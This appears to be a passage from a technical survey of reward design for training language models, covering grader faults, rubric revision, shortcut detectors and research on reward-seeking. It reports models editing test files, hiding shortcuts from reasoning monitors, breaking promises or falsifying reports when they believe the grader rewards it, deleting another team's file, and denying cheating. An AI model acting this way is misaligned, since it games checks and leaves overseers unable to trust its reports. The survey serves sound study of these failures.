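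Losses can occur within the target task too. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that training tends to push a model's chance of solving each problem towards either 1 or 0. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 10% of the time, and after training it always solves the first and never the second. Averaged over the two problems, its success rate on a first try rises from 30% to 50%, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 tries falls from 98% to 50%.

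*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tracked 150 problems with 320 attempts at each. After 50 training steps, the model could solve 91 of them at least once. By step 275, it could solve only 58 of those and no new ones. The model solved none of the 33 lost problems even with up to 2,048 attempts at each. It solved all 33 comparison problems within 64 attempts, so the loss is unlikely to be due to too few attempts.

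In other runs, the model does learn to solve new problems. *PRISM* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Granite model steadily improved on programming tasks that it had never solved at the start. *Understanding Diversity Collapse* found gains and losses in the same run, and the model later stopped solving some of the problems it had gained. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes most of the decline in success over many tries to problems the model could already solve, and reports that training only on hard problems steadily improved results on those problems.

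The team should list which problems each checkpoint gained and lost rather than rely on totals. With hundreds of attempts on each problem, some gains will be luck. If a guess has a 1% chance of being right, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. Someone should therefore read the reasoning behind a rare success before counting it.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol based on problems they found in the studies they surveyed. A short version for a training project would include:

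- the training grader's version, prompt and settings, and the same details for the grader that produced the final results
- both of the training grader's error rates on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training, with intervals, and how it handled trick answers
- the reference score beside the training reward throughout the run
- results for the final checkpoint as well as the best one, for every seed
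- success on one try and on several, with problems gained and lost, and results by category
- control runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone
- results on a second model family and on tasks newer than the models, with a test for contamination
- how the team checked the answer keys, and the grader's verdicts and code, so that others can check them

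## Revising the criteria during and between runs

When the reward and the reference score diverge, the reference labels may be wrong, although teams usually suspect the grader first. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges that look for factual errors in answers based on source documents. The researchers planted a false claim, then had people review 25 answers that avoided the claim but that a judge had flagged anyway. None was a clear false alarm. In 22 the judge had found a different, genuine error, two had the wrong label, and one was unclear. Retraining the judge on labels that treated these answers as error-free would have taught it to miss real errors.

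### Finding the fault

The designer can take a few dozen disputed rollouts and check four things in order:

1. The task. Does the reference solution pass, does an empty attempt fail, and can someone succeed from the description alone?
2. The grader. A person applies the written criteria literally. If their verdict differs from the grader's, the grader is wrong.
3. The criteria. If the two verdicts agree, someone who hasn't seen the criteria compares the rollout with a lower-scoring one. If they prefer the lower-scoring one, the criteria reward the wrong thing.
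4. The policy. If everything else is sound, the policy hasn't learned the task yet.

The order matters because a wrong answer key makes a good grader look too strict, and an impossible task makes a capable policy look weak.

| Fault | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Repair the description, tests or key, or drop the task | Other tasks from the same source may share the fault |
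| Grader | Fix the rule, rewrite the prompt or retrain the judge | The criteria may still reward the wrong thing |
| Criteria | Add, split, remove or reweight them | The grader may misjudge the new ones |
| Policy | Easier tasks, partial credit or supervised examples | Old habits may persist |

Gupta and Joshi stress the difference between a faulty grader and faulty criteria, since a better grader fixes only the first. Simple repairs can be very effective when the grader is at fault. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of tool-using agents in which closing loopholes in the graders cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success unchanged.

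After a repair to the criteria, it is usually safer to restart from a checkpoint saved before the bad habit spread than to continue the run. In the arithmetic experiments with planted errors, policies usually kept a rewarded habit even when a correct grader scored some of the steps.

### Adding criteria while the policy trains

Some faults appear only once training has begun. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of policies that learn to praise their own advice. Their method adds criteria before every update:

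1. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight responses and a control policy writes eight more. The control is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step.
2. A model compares the responses in pairs, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria.
3. The model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A grader scores the current policy's responses on the human-written and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

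The rubric can change between steps, as long as all the responses in a GRPO group get the same version.

Missing criteria can distort the update by at most an amount proportional to their total weight, according to a proof that assumes the criteria already in the rubric are correct. This is a reason to add criteria that users care about, but the bound does not apply when a model adds bad ones.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards. The last column comes from separate runs on expert science and mathematics questions.

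| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Expert rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 33.6 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 39.2 |
| With criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 40.9 |
| With criteria from pairs, untrained control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| With criteria from pairs, previous-step control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 41.5 |

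Comparing pairs of responses produced better criteria than reading single responses, but the gain on AlpacaEval depends heavily on length. Adding criteria from pairs raised the ordinary win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%, while the length-adjusted win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. Some of the added criteria discouraged excessive use of lists, but they evidently did not remove the incentive to write more.

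In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used changing rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. Before training, a rubric-writing model writes criteria for each question from documents found by a search, and these stay in place throughout the run. At each step, the rubric-writing model also reads all the responses to a question and what their searches found, then writes two kinds of new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful discoveries, and negative criteria penalize faults such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. After grading, the software drops any added criterion on which every response scored the same, and keeps a limited number of those with the widest spread of scores.

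The permanent criteria are an important safeguard because the software drops an added criterion once every response meets it, and the policy could then stop meeting it without losing reward. Another weakness of sorting by spread is that a criterion the grader judges at random also produces widely spread scores. A designer who copies the method should grade some responses twice and discard criteria whose grades often change.

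Training without the evolving criteria lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. The source of the permanent criteria mattered about as much. In shorter runs without evolving criteria, the average score rose from 54.7 to 54.8 with one general rubric, to 55.6 with rubrics written from the question alone, and to 56.7 with rubrics based on a search. The method also worked when Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu began, wrote and applied the rubrics in place of a stronger model. The gain over supervised training was then 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 using GPT-4.1 and its smaller version.

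When the rubric changes during training, the training reward no longer measures progress, because a reward of 0.6 at step 100 and a reward of 0.6 at step 1,000 are based on different criteria. Rezaei and colleagues therefore tested every checkpoint against fixed human-written rubrics. Given the modest gains, a team without the software to revise the rubric during training could reasonably start by revising it by hand between runs.

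### Retraining a judge on its mistakes

If the criteria are sound but a model judge keeps accepting the same bad answers, the designer can train the judge to reject them. Gupta and Joshi describe how Li, Wu and Liu did this with the judge that had made five of ten mathematics runs collapse. They searched for short texts that made the judge approve wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge on those texts. Over ten seeds, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42. The median fell from 168 to 40, so much of the drop in the average came from preventing a few runs with very many false positives. The retrained judges prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets.

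But when the researchers searched again, they found new pieces of text that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Retraining had fixed the weaknesses that the policies were exploiting but left others. A designer should therefore repeat the search after each round of retraining, and test the judge on tricks not in its training data.

Retraining can also make a judge harsher without making it more accurate. *OSReward* (2026) trained a judge of computer-use agents, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning aimed at failures it had accepted as successes. The second stage caught more failures but rejected more real successes, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The change may still be worthwhile, because wrongly accepted failures are the errors a policy can exploit.

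The reward used to train a judge by reinforcement learning needs as much care as any other. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a judge of programs on a pool in which 85% were faulty, and rewarded only the right verdict. A judge could therefore score 85% by always answering "rejected". The reward rose while accuracy on validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The judge also stopped checking programs, and its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one. Under the paper's full reward, a judge that rejects a compiling program gets most of the credit only if it also supplies a valid input that breaks the program.

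### Penalties for detected shortcuts

Another common remedy is to run a detector on each rollout and subtract points when it finds a shortcut. Suppose a shortcut always passes the tests and an honest attempt passes 20% of the time. If the detector has an 80% chance of catching each shortcut and the penalty is λ, a shortcut earns 1 − 0.8λ on average and an honest attempt earns 0.2, so the honest attempt earns more only if λ exceeds 1. If the detector instead catches every shortcut of one kind and none of another, the undetected kind earns 1 whatever the penalty is, and the policy can increase its reward by switching to it.

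*hacktrace* (2026) tested the size of the penalty and the quality of the detector by training Qwen3-8B on programming problems. The detector gives each rollout a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and training subtracts λ times that score from the reward. With λ = 0.5, 81% of the passing solutions still cheated after 120 steps. With λ = 1, longer training brought cheating down to 0.0%, and 21.3% of attempts passed honestly. A penalty based on the model's self-reports, with the same λ, left cheating at 50.9% and honest passes at 12.5%.

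A detector that relied on word frequencies failed when used in the reward, even with λ = 10. It had been good at separating shortcuts from honest solutions, but by step 240 it missed 339 of 344 shortcuts, and 46% of passing rollouts cheated. The main detector, which was not part of that reward, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. Even when a penalty works, the detector it uses can no longer provide independent evidence of that, which is a good argument for keeping at least one detector out of the reward.

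Google found a related problem by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

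In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden, such discussion stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. It was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. Anyone reading that reasoning to find shortcuts would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was actually growing.

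### Keeping the detector out of the reward

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, propose GRAFT, a method that uses a detector without changing any rewards. They add two small sets of new parameters to a model and leave the original ones fixed. When the detector flags a rollout, the update changes only the set they plan to discard. Other rollouts update both sets. After training, they remove the disposable set, which also removes the shortcuts if the method has worked.

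In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on an arithmetic game in which it could cheat in several ways, only one of which the detector recognised. With a reward penalty, the detected kind disappeared, but the model cheated in another way on about 26% of rollouts. Penalties of different sizes gave similar results. A team that relied on the detector would have concluded that the model no longer cheated. With GRAFT, cheating fell to almost zero once the disposable parameters were removed. On a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before training. When both sets of parameters were updated on every rollout and one set was then removed, cheating remained at about 22%, so the improvement depended on separating the updates.

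The likely reason in this experiment is that the detected shortcut kept earning its full reward during training, so finding other shortcuts would have added little reward. In some of the smaller experiments, the policy did find others, and the researchers aren't sure why the method still worked in those cases.

The evidence for GRAFT is early. Besides the 8-billion-parameter model, the reinforcement learning experiments used only a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments. A test with a 32-billion-parameter model used supervised training, with one seed per method. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which penalties fail, and did not test language models as detectors. Removing the disposable parameters can also remove useful skills, and GRAFT often performed worse on the task than a penalty did. For now, it makes sense to try GRAFT where a penalty has already produced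 shortcuts that only a separate check can find.

### A new signal in GPT-4o

A revision can also do damage by weakening a reward that was working. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Other changes in the update had also looked beneficial individually, but their combination may have contributed to the problem.

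Adding user ratings to a reward can make training favor flattery, even if the old reward is unchanged. Suppose the old reward gives an honest reply 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the old reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply scores higher when 0.4w > 0.3(1 − w), or when w is above about 0.43.

The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the positive user signals, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because the new reward was also based on people's approval.

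Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try models early and comment on them.

Anthropic had to make a similar revision in 2026, after its pre-release audits failed to detect severe misalignment. It added tests for the behavior, including a misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution, and renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that encouraged it.

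### How a held-out set wears out

Teams tend to use the same test for every revision. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *The reusable holdout* how this can inflate scores. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. They then kept features that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of these features was right on 63% of the held-out examples, although its true accuracy was 50%. The held-out score was inflated because the held-out examples had been used to choose the features, even though the classifier was never trained on them in the usual sense.

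One way to reduce overfitting to a held-out set is to put a program between it and the analyst. If the training and held-out results are close, the program returns only the training result. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out result with some noise added. It gives only a limited number of these noisy answers, so the analyst learns little about particular held-out examples. With a few hundred tasks, as in most agent evaluations, the noise needed would probably hide the differences a team wants to measure.

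Later retests suggest that ordinary reuse of a test set does less harm than this experiment might imply. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, an image collection that researchers had tested against for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but models that had done better on the old set still tended to do better on the new one. The researchers attribute the fall to slightly harder images rather than repeated tuning.

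Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested language models on new problems written in the style of GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while many of the leading models showed little difference. Memorized problems probably explain part of the gap, so it doesn't measure the effect of repeated tuning alone.

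Revising a rubric is riskier than picking the best of several models, because the designer reads individual failures. A held-out question that prompts a new criterion belongs in the development set from then on.

### Versions and re-scoring

The team should store every score with the exact version of the tasks, grader, prompt and criteria that produced it, because small changes to these can affect scores more than a training run does. Gupta and Joshi report that changing only the method of extracting answers can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. The team should also fix the version of any judge model hosted by another company, or its grading may change without the team changing anything.

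Whenever the grader changes, the team should re-score the old checkpoints. Suppose the old grader rejected 0.5 when the expected answer was 1/2. The previous policy scored 60% with that grader and scores 65% with the corrected one. If the new policy scores 66% with the corrected grader, the policy improved by only 1 point, and the other 5 points of the difference between 60% and 66% came from the change of grader. If the team saved the old rollouts, the new grader can mark them without running the old checkpoints again. If the task description or the agent's tools change, the old checkpoints have to attempt the tasks again.

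The grader needs its own regression suite of human-marked answers, known tricks and correct answers that earlier versions rejected. A new version should pass this suite before supplying any rewards. Where possible, the team should change one component at a time. It should also test the changes together, because the GPT-4o changes looked harmless individually.

The team should not use the final held-out set until it has frozen the checkpoint and the grader. Someone outside the training team can keep the set, record each use and report only the overall score. If the result leads to another revision, the next final evaluation needs new tasks. For example, a company with a support queue can set aside each month's tickets before anyone on the training team reads them.

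## What training on a grader teaches beyond the task

A policy trained against thousands of graders may learn something about graders in general and apply it to tasks outside its training. Repairing a test suite removes one shortcut, but the policy may still have learned to look for whatever earns a reward.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking is a behavior, such as editing the test files so that a broken program passes, while reward-seeking is a motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition covers training graders, benchmark scoring and monitors that watch a model in use. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses a narrower definition, in which a reward-seeker wants a high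 reward on the current episode. It argues that some similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

A model can hack its reward without being reward-seeking, and the reverse is also true. The policies that learned to open with "Certainly!" in the arithmetic experiments were hacking their reward, but they didn't need any idea of a grader. A reward-seeking policy with an accurate grader does the task exactly as intended, because that earns the reward. On such a task, nobody can tell it apart from a policy that wants to do what the user asked. The two policies behave differently only when the grader is wrong, absent, or no longer matters to the reward-seeking policy.

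A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of reward-seeking, but models can also track graders without writing about them. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 discussed graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Training can also stop a model from mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning while it still takes them, as Google's accident with Gemini 4 Argon showed.

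### Teaching a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues measured how models' behavior changes when their beliefs about the grader change. They made two copies of a model, taught them opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, and compared their behavior on the same tasks.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt worked badly because models sometimes recognised the test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead fine-tuned each copy on invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that treated the belief as fact. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences, because the copies might have just imitated that behaviour.

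They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. A model taught only that the grader prefers double quotes may start using them because it generalizes that preference to users. Each set of documents therefore gave the grader and users opposite preferences. One copy of the model trained on documents in which the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single quotes, and the other trained on the reverse. Each set contained about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users.

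If R₁ is how often the first copy uses double quotes and R₂ is how often the second does, then

gap = ln(R₁ ÷ (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ ÷ (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The gap is measured in log odds because habits already near 0% or 100% have little room to move. A difference between 40% and 60% gives a gap of about 0.8, as does a difference between 97.8% and 99%.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party for the grader and leadership versions on all four sets of coding tasks. For the version trained to please users, it found a slight preference for the grader over the user on three of the four. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already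 leaned towards the grader. That's plausible, but it also means that a small gap in either direction is weak evidence about a model whose motives are unknown.

### Four checkpoints of o3

The team then applied the method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3, which aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. They compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law, which they included as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions, making 144 in all. Every copy attempted 14 kinds of coding task.

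On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints just absorb documents better, since that should have widened all the gaps.

The trend was strong on short Python problems and on a task that involved breaking a promise, but weaker and mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why. The models may seek reward less on those tasks, or may fail to recall the documents while working on them.

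### Keeping a promise or finishing the task

Quotation marks matter little, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty. In one task, an agent needs a restricted file-editing tool to finish its work. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it can succeed only by breaking its promise.

One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

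| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both checkpoints broke more promises in the first column than in the second, the opposite of what a model that followed its developers would do. The difference was much larger for the late checkpoint. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report.

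The 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught the late checkpoint to lie. It had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents. What changed its behavior was learning that the grader rewards honesty, which cut the rate to 9%. Learning that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty had almost no effect when the grader was said to want the opposite. In one transcript, the model recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass, and then made the promise and broke it. (The researchers picked that transcript as an example, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.)

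The 9% is the more worrying figure for anyone who evaluates models. That copy would have scored well on an honesty test, but its score would have depended on what it believed about its grader.

### How much the artificial setup matters

The size of any single gap is hard to interpret, because no real model learns about its grader from thousands of invented memos. The documents might also be more believable about one party than another, or the fine-tuning might change the model in other ways. These problems matter less when comparing checkpoints, because every checkpoint was trained on the same documents. A badly written memo about OpenAI's leadership would have affected the early checkpoint as well as the late one.

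The late checkpoint may remember facts about graders better than facts about other parties, and this explanation is harder to rule out. In one transcript, it recalled which quotation marks the grader preferred but not which ones leadership preferred, so it wasn't choosing between the two. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately accounted for the trend.

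Each reported rate also comes from a single fine-tuned copy. When the team repeated one setting five times with a smaller model and an earlier recipe, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. The five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so the real variation is probably larger. It would have to be far larger to explain a difference of 78 points.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that released models receive. The results therefore show that reinforcement learning can produce a model that follows its grader against its developers' wishes, but not how often released models do this.

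### What spreads from a learned shortcut

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. The reward came from unit tests in files the models could edit, so both learned to edit those files. The researchers then taught copies of each model opposite beliefs about whether the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) or ordinary loops. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models used comprehensions when they believed the grader preferred them, averaged over the three opposing parties.

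| Model | Before shortcut training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents never mentioned test files. If gpt-oss-120b had learned only to edit test files, the way it writes lists should not have changed, so it seems to have learned something broader about pleasing graders. The effect was smaller in Kimi K2.5, which matches Redwood's impression that reward-seeking was weaker in that model.

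However, the comparison is only between models before and after training. The o3 results suggest that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking by itself, so some of the rise may have come from the extra training rather than the shortcut. To find out whether a faulty grader caused the rise, a designer would also need to train models on the same tasks for just as long with tests they couldn't edit.

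Learned shortcuts may also lead to worse behavior than an odd coding style. Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training. They attribute this to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from the task. InternetUA's news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes a similar result from an August 2026 Anthropic study, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

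One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. Suppose an agent earns the reward by editing a test file. Training reinforces disobedience if the instructions forbade this, but if they allowed any way of passing the tests, it reinforces something the agent had permission to do. The action and the reward are the same in both cases, but permission gives the model less reason to learn that the grader rewards behavior its developers don't want.

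According to Højmark and colleagues, inoculation prompting helps only partly. They cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who warn that common remedies can hide misalignment until something in the context triggers it. Inoculation prompting also leaves the faulty grader in place, so training still rewards the shortcut. It makes most sense for shortcuts that the designer knows about but can't yet remove. If the policy can edit its own tests, making the test files read-only is a better fix.

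Not every faulty grader has such effects. The weak MBPP tests mostly rewarded ordinary mistakes, and the policy didn't learn to exploit them more often. Editing a test file works on many tasks and is plainly aimed at the grader, which may be why models learn a broader lesson from it, although nobody has compared the two kinds of grader error directly.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

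Developers often train a model on more kinds of task to stop it from learning narrow tricks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, suggests that this can have the unwelcome side effect of encouraging the model to seek reward. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, as seeking reward does.

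As a simplified example, suppose a trick works in only one environment and starts out 100 times as common there as reward-seeking, which works everywhere. Both earn the full reward wherever they work. If every training step rewarded a strategy, the whole training budget would make it 400 times as common relative to the alternatives. With the budget split equally among N environments, only one step in N rewards the trick, so it grows by a factor of 400^(1/N), while reward-seeking still grows by a factor of 400.

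| Environments | Growth of the trick | Growth of reward-seeking | More common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 times | 400 times | The trick, by 100 to 1 |
| 2 | 20 times | 400 times | The trick, by 5 to 1 |
| 4 | 4.5 times | 400 times | The trick, by 1.1 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 times | 400 times | Reward-seeking, by 2.2 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.06 times | 400 times | Reward-seeking, by 3.8 to 1 |

*Physics of RL*, a separate analysis, reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model. In the model, enough variety in training always makes reward-seeking win, but the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs. The boundary between winning and losing is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, variety has to increase by a roughly constant factor.

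The calculation assumes that what the policy learns about graders in one environment carries over fully to the others. If a policy learns to think about unit tests in programming tasks but not about rubrics in medical ones, training on varied environments favors reward-seeking less.

If the graders are accurate, doing what the user wants also works on every task, so variety alone favors neither that strategy nor reward-seeking. Reward-seeking gains an advantage on tasks where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, so every exploitable error favors a policy that attends to the grader rather than the task. Fixing those errors removes the advantage but not any reward-seeking the policy has already learned, because a reward-seeker scores just as well on correctly graded tasks.

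For the same reason, adding safety tasks may help less than it seems to. A reward-seeker that is penalized for lying may learn that this grader checks for lies, and keep lying where it expects no check. Højmark and colleagues cite some preliminary support from earlier work by Schoen and colleagues, whose alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Methods that act on detected shortcuts, such as GRAFT, have a related limit, because a reward-seeker on a well-graded task takes no shortcut to detect.

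### Cheating by current models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes how often current agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, crosses a boundary, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software builds, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

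These are some of the rates from the tracker and from press reports of its results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

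Google's three models differ from one another more than some of the companies do, so a model's developer doesn't reliably predict how it behaves. A model with a low average can also still have a problem in one kind of task. If it cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, it would score 0.8%.

Højmark and colleagues report that in June 2026 METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% in Gray Swan's test in November suggests that OpenAI's models have improved a great deal, but METR and Gray Swan used different tasks and different definitions of cheating, so comparing the two results doesn't show how large the improvement was.

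Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in tests of hacking skills, without prompting any model to cheat. It used a language model to read each attempt and flag actions that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. The institute treats its counts as minimums because this monitor can miss cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Asking a model whether it cheated is therefore a weak check.

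None of these tests measures reward-seeking directly. The agent that deleted the shared file may have been careless, or may have wanted the task to look finished. Still, if a model often takes shortcuts in these tests, a user should expect some of the same in similar work. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the model may avoid shortcuts generally or only when it thinks someone is checking. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 9% of the time with one belief about its grader and 87% of the time with another, and a single test would have produced only one of those figures.

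To learn more about unobserved behavior, a designer has to vary whether the model expects to be observed. The easiest way is to run the same tasks with and without a mention of grading or monitoring, and use a reference grader to check both versions for shortcuts. If the model takes many more shortcuts without the mention, its good behavior depends partly on expecting a check. Equal rates are less informative, because a capable model may infer from either version that it is being tested.

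Fine-tuning copies on opposite beliefs is harder for a model to detect, and a team can do it with one pair of copies per checkpoint instead of 36. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap between the copies during training could be a sign that the grader has begun to reward something the model recognises as unintended. They haven't tested this as an alarm, and they had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably. If a team finds no gap, the model may not seek reward, or it may not have absorbed the documents. To help tell which, the team could deliberately train a second model to please the grader and check that the same documents produce a gap in that one.
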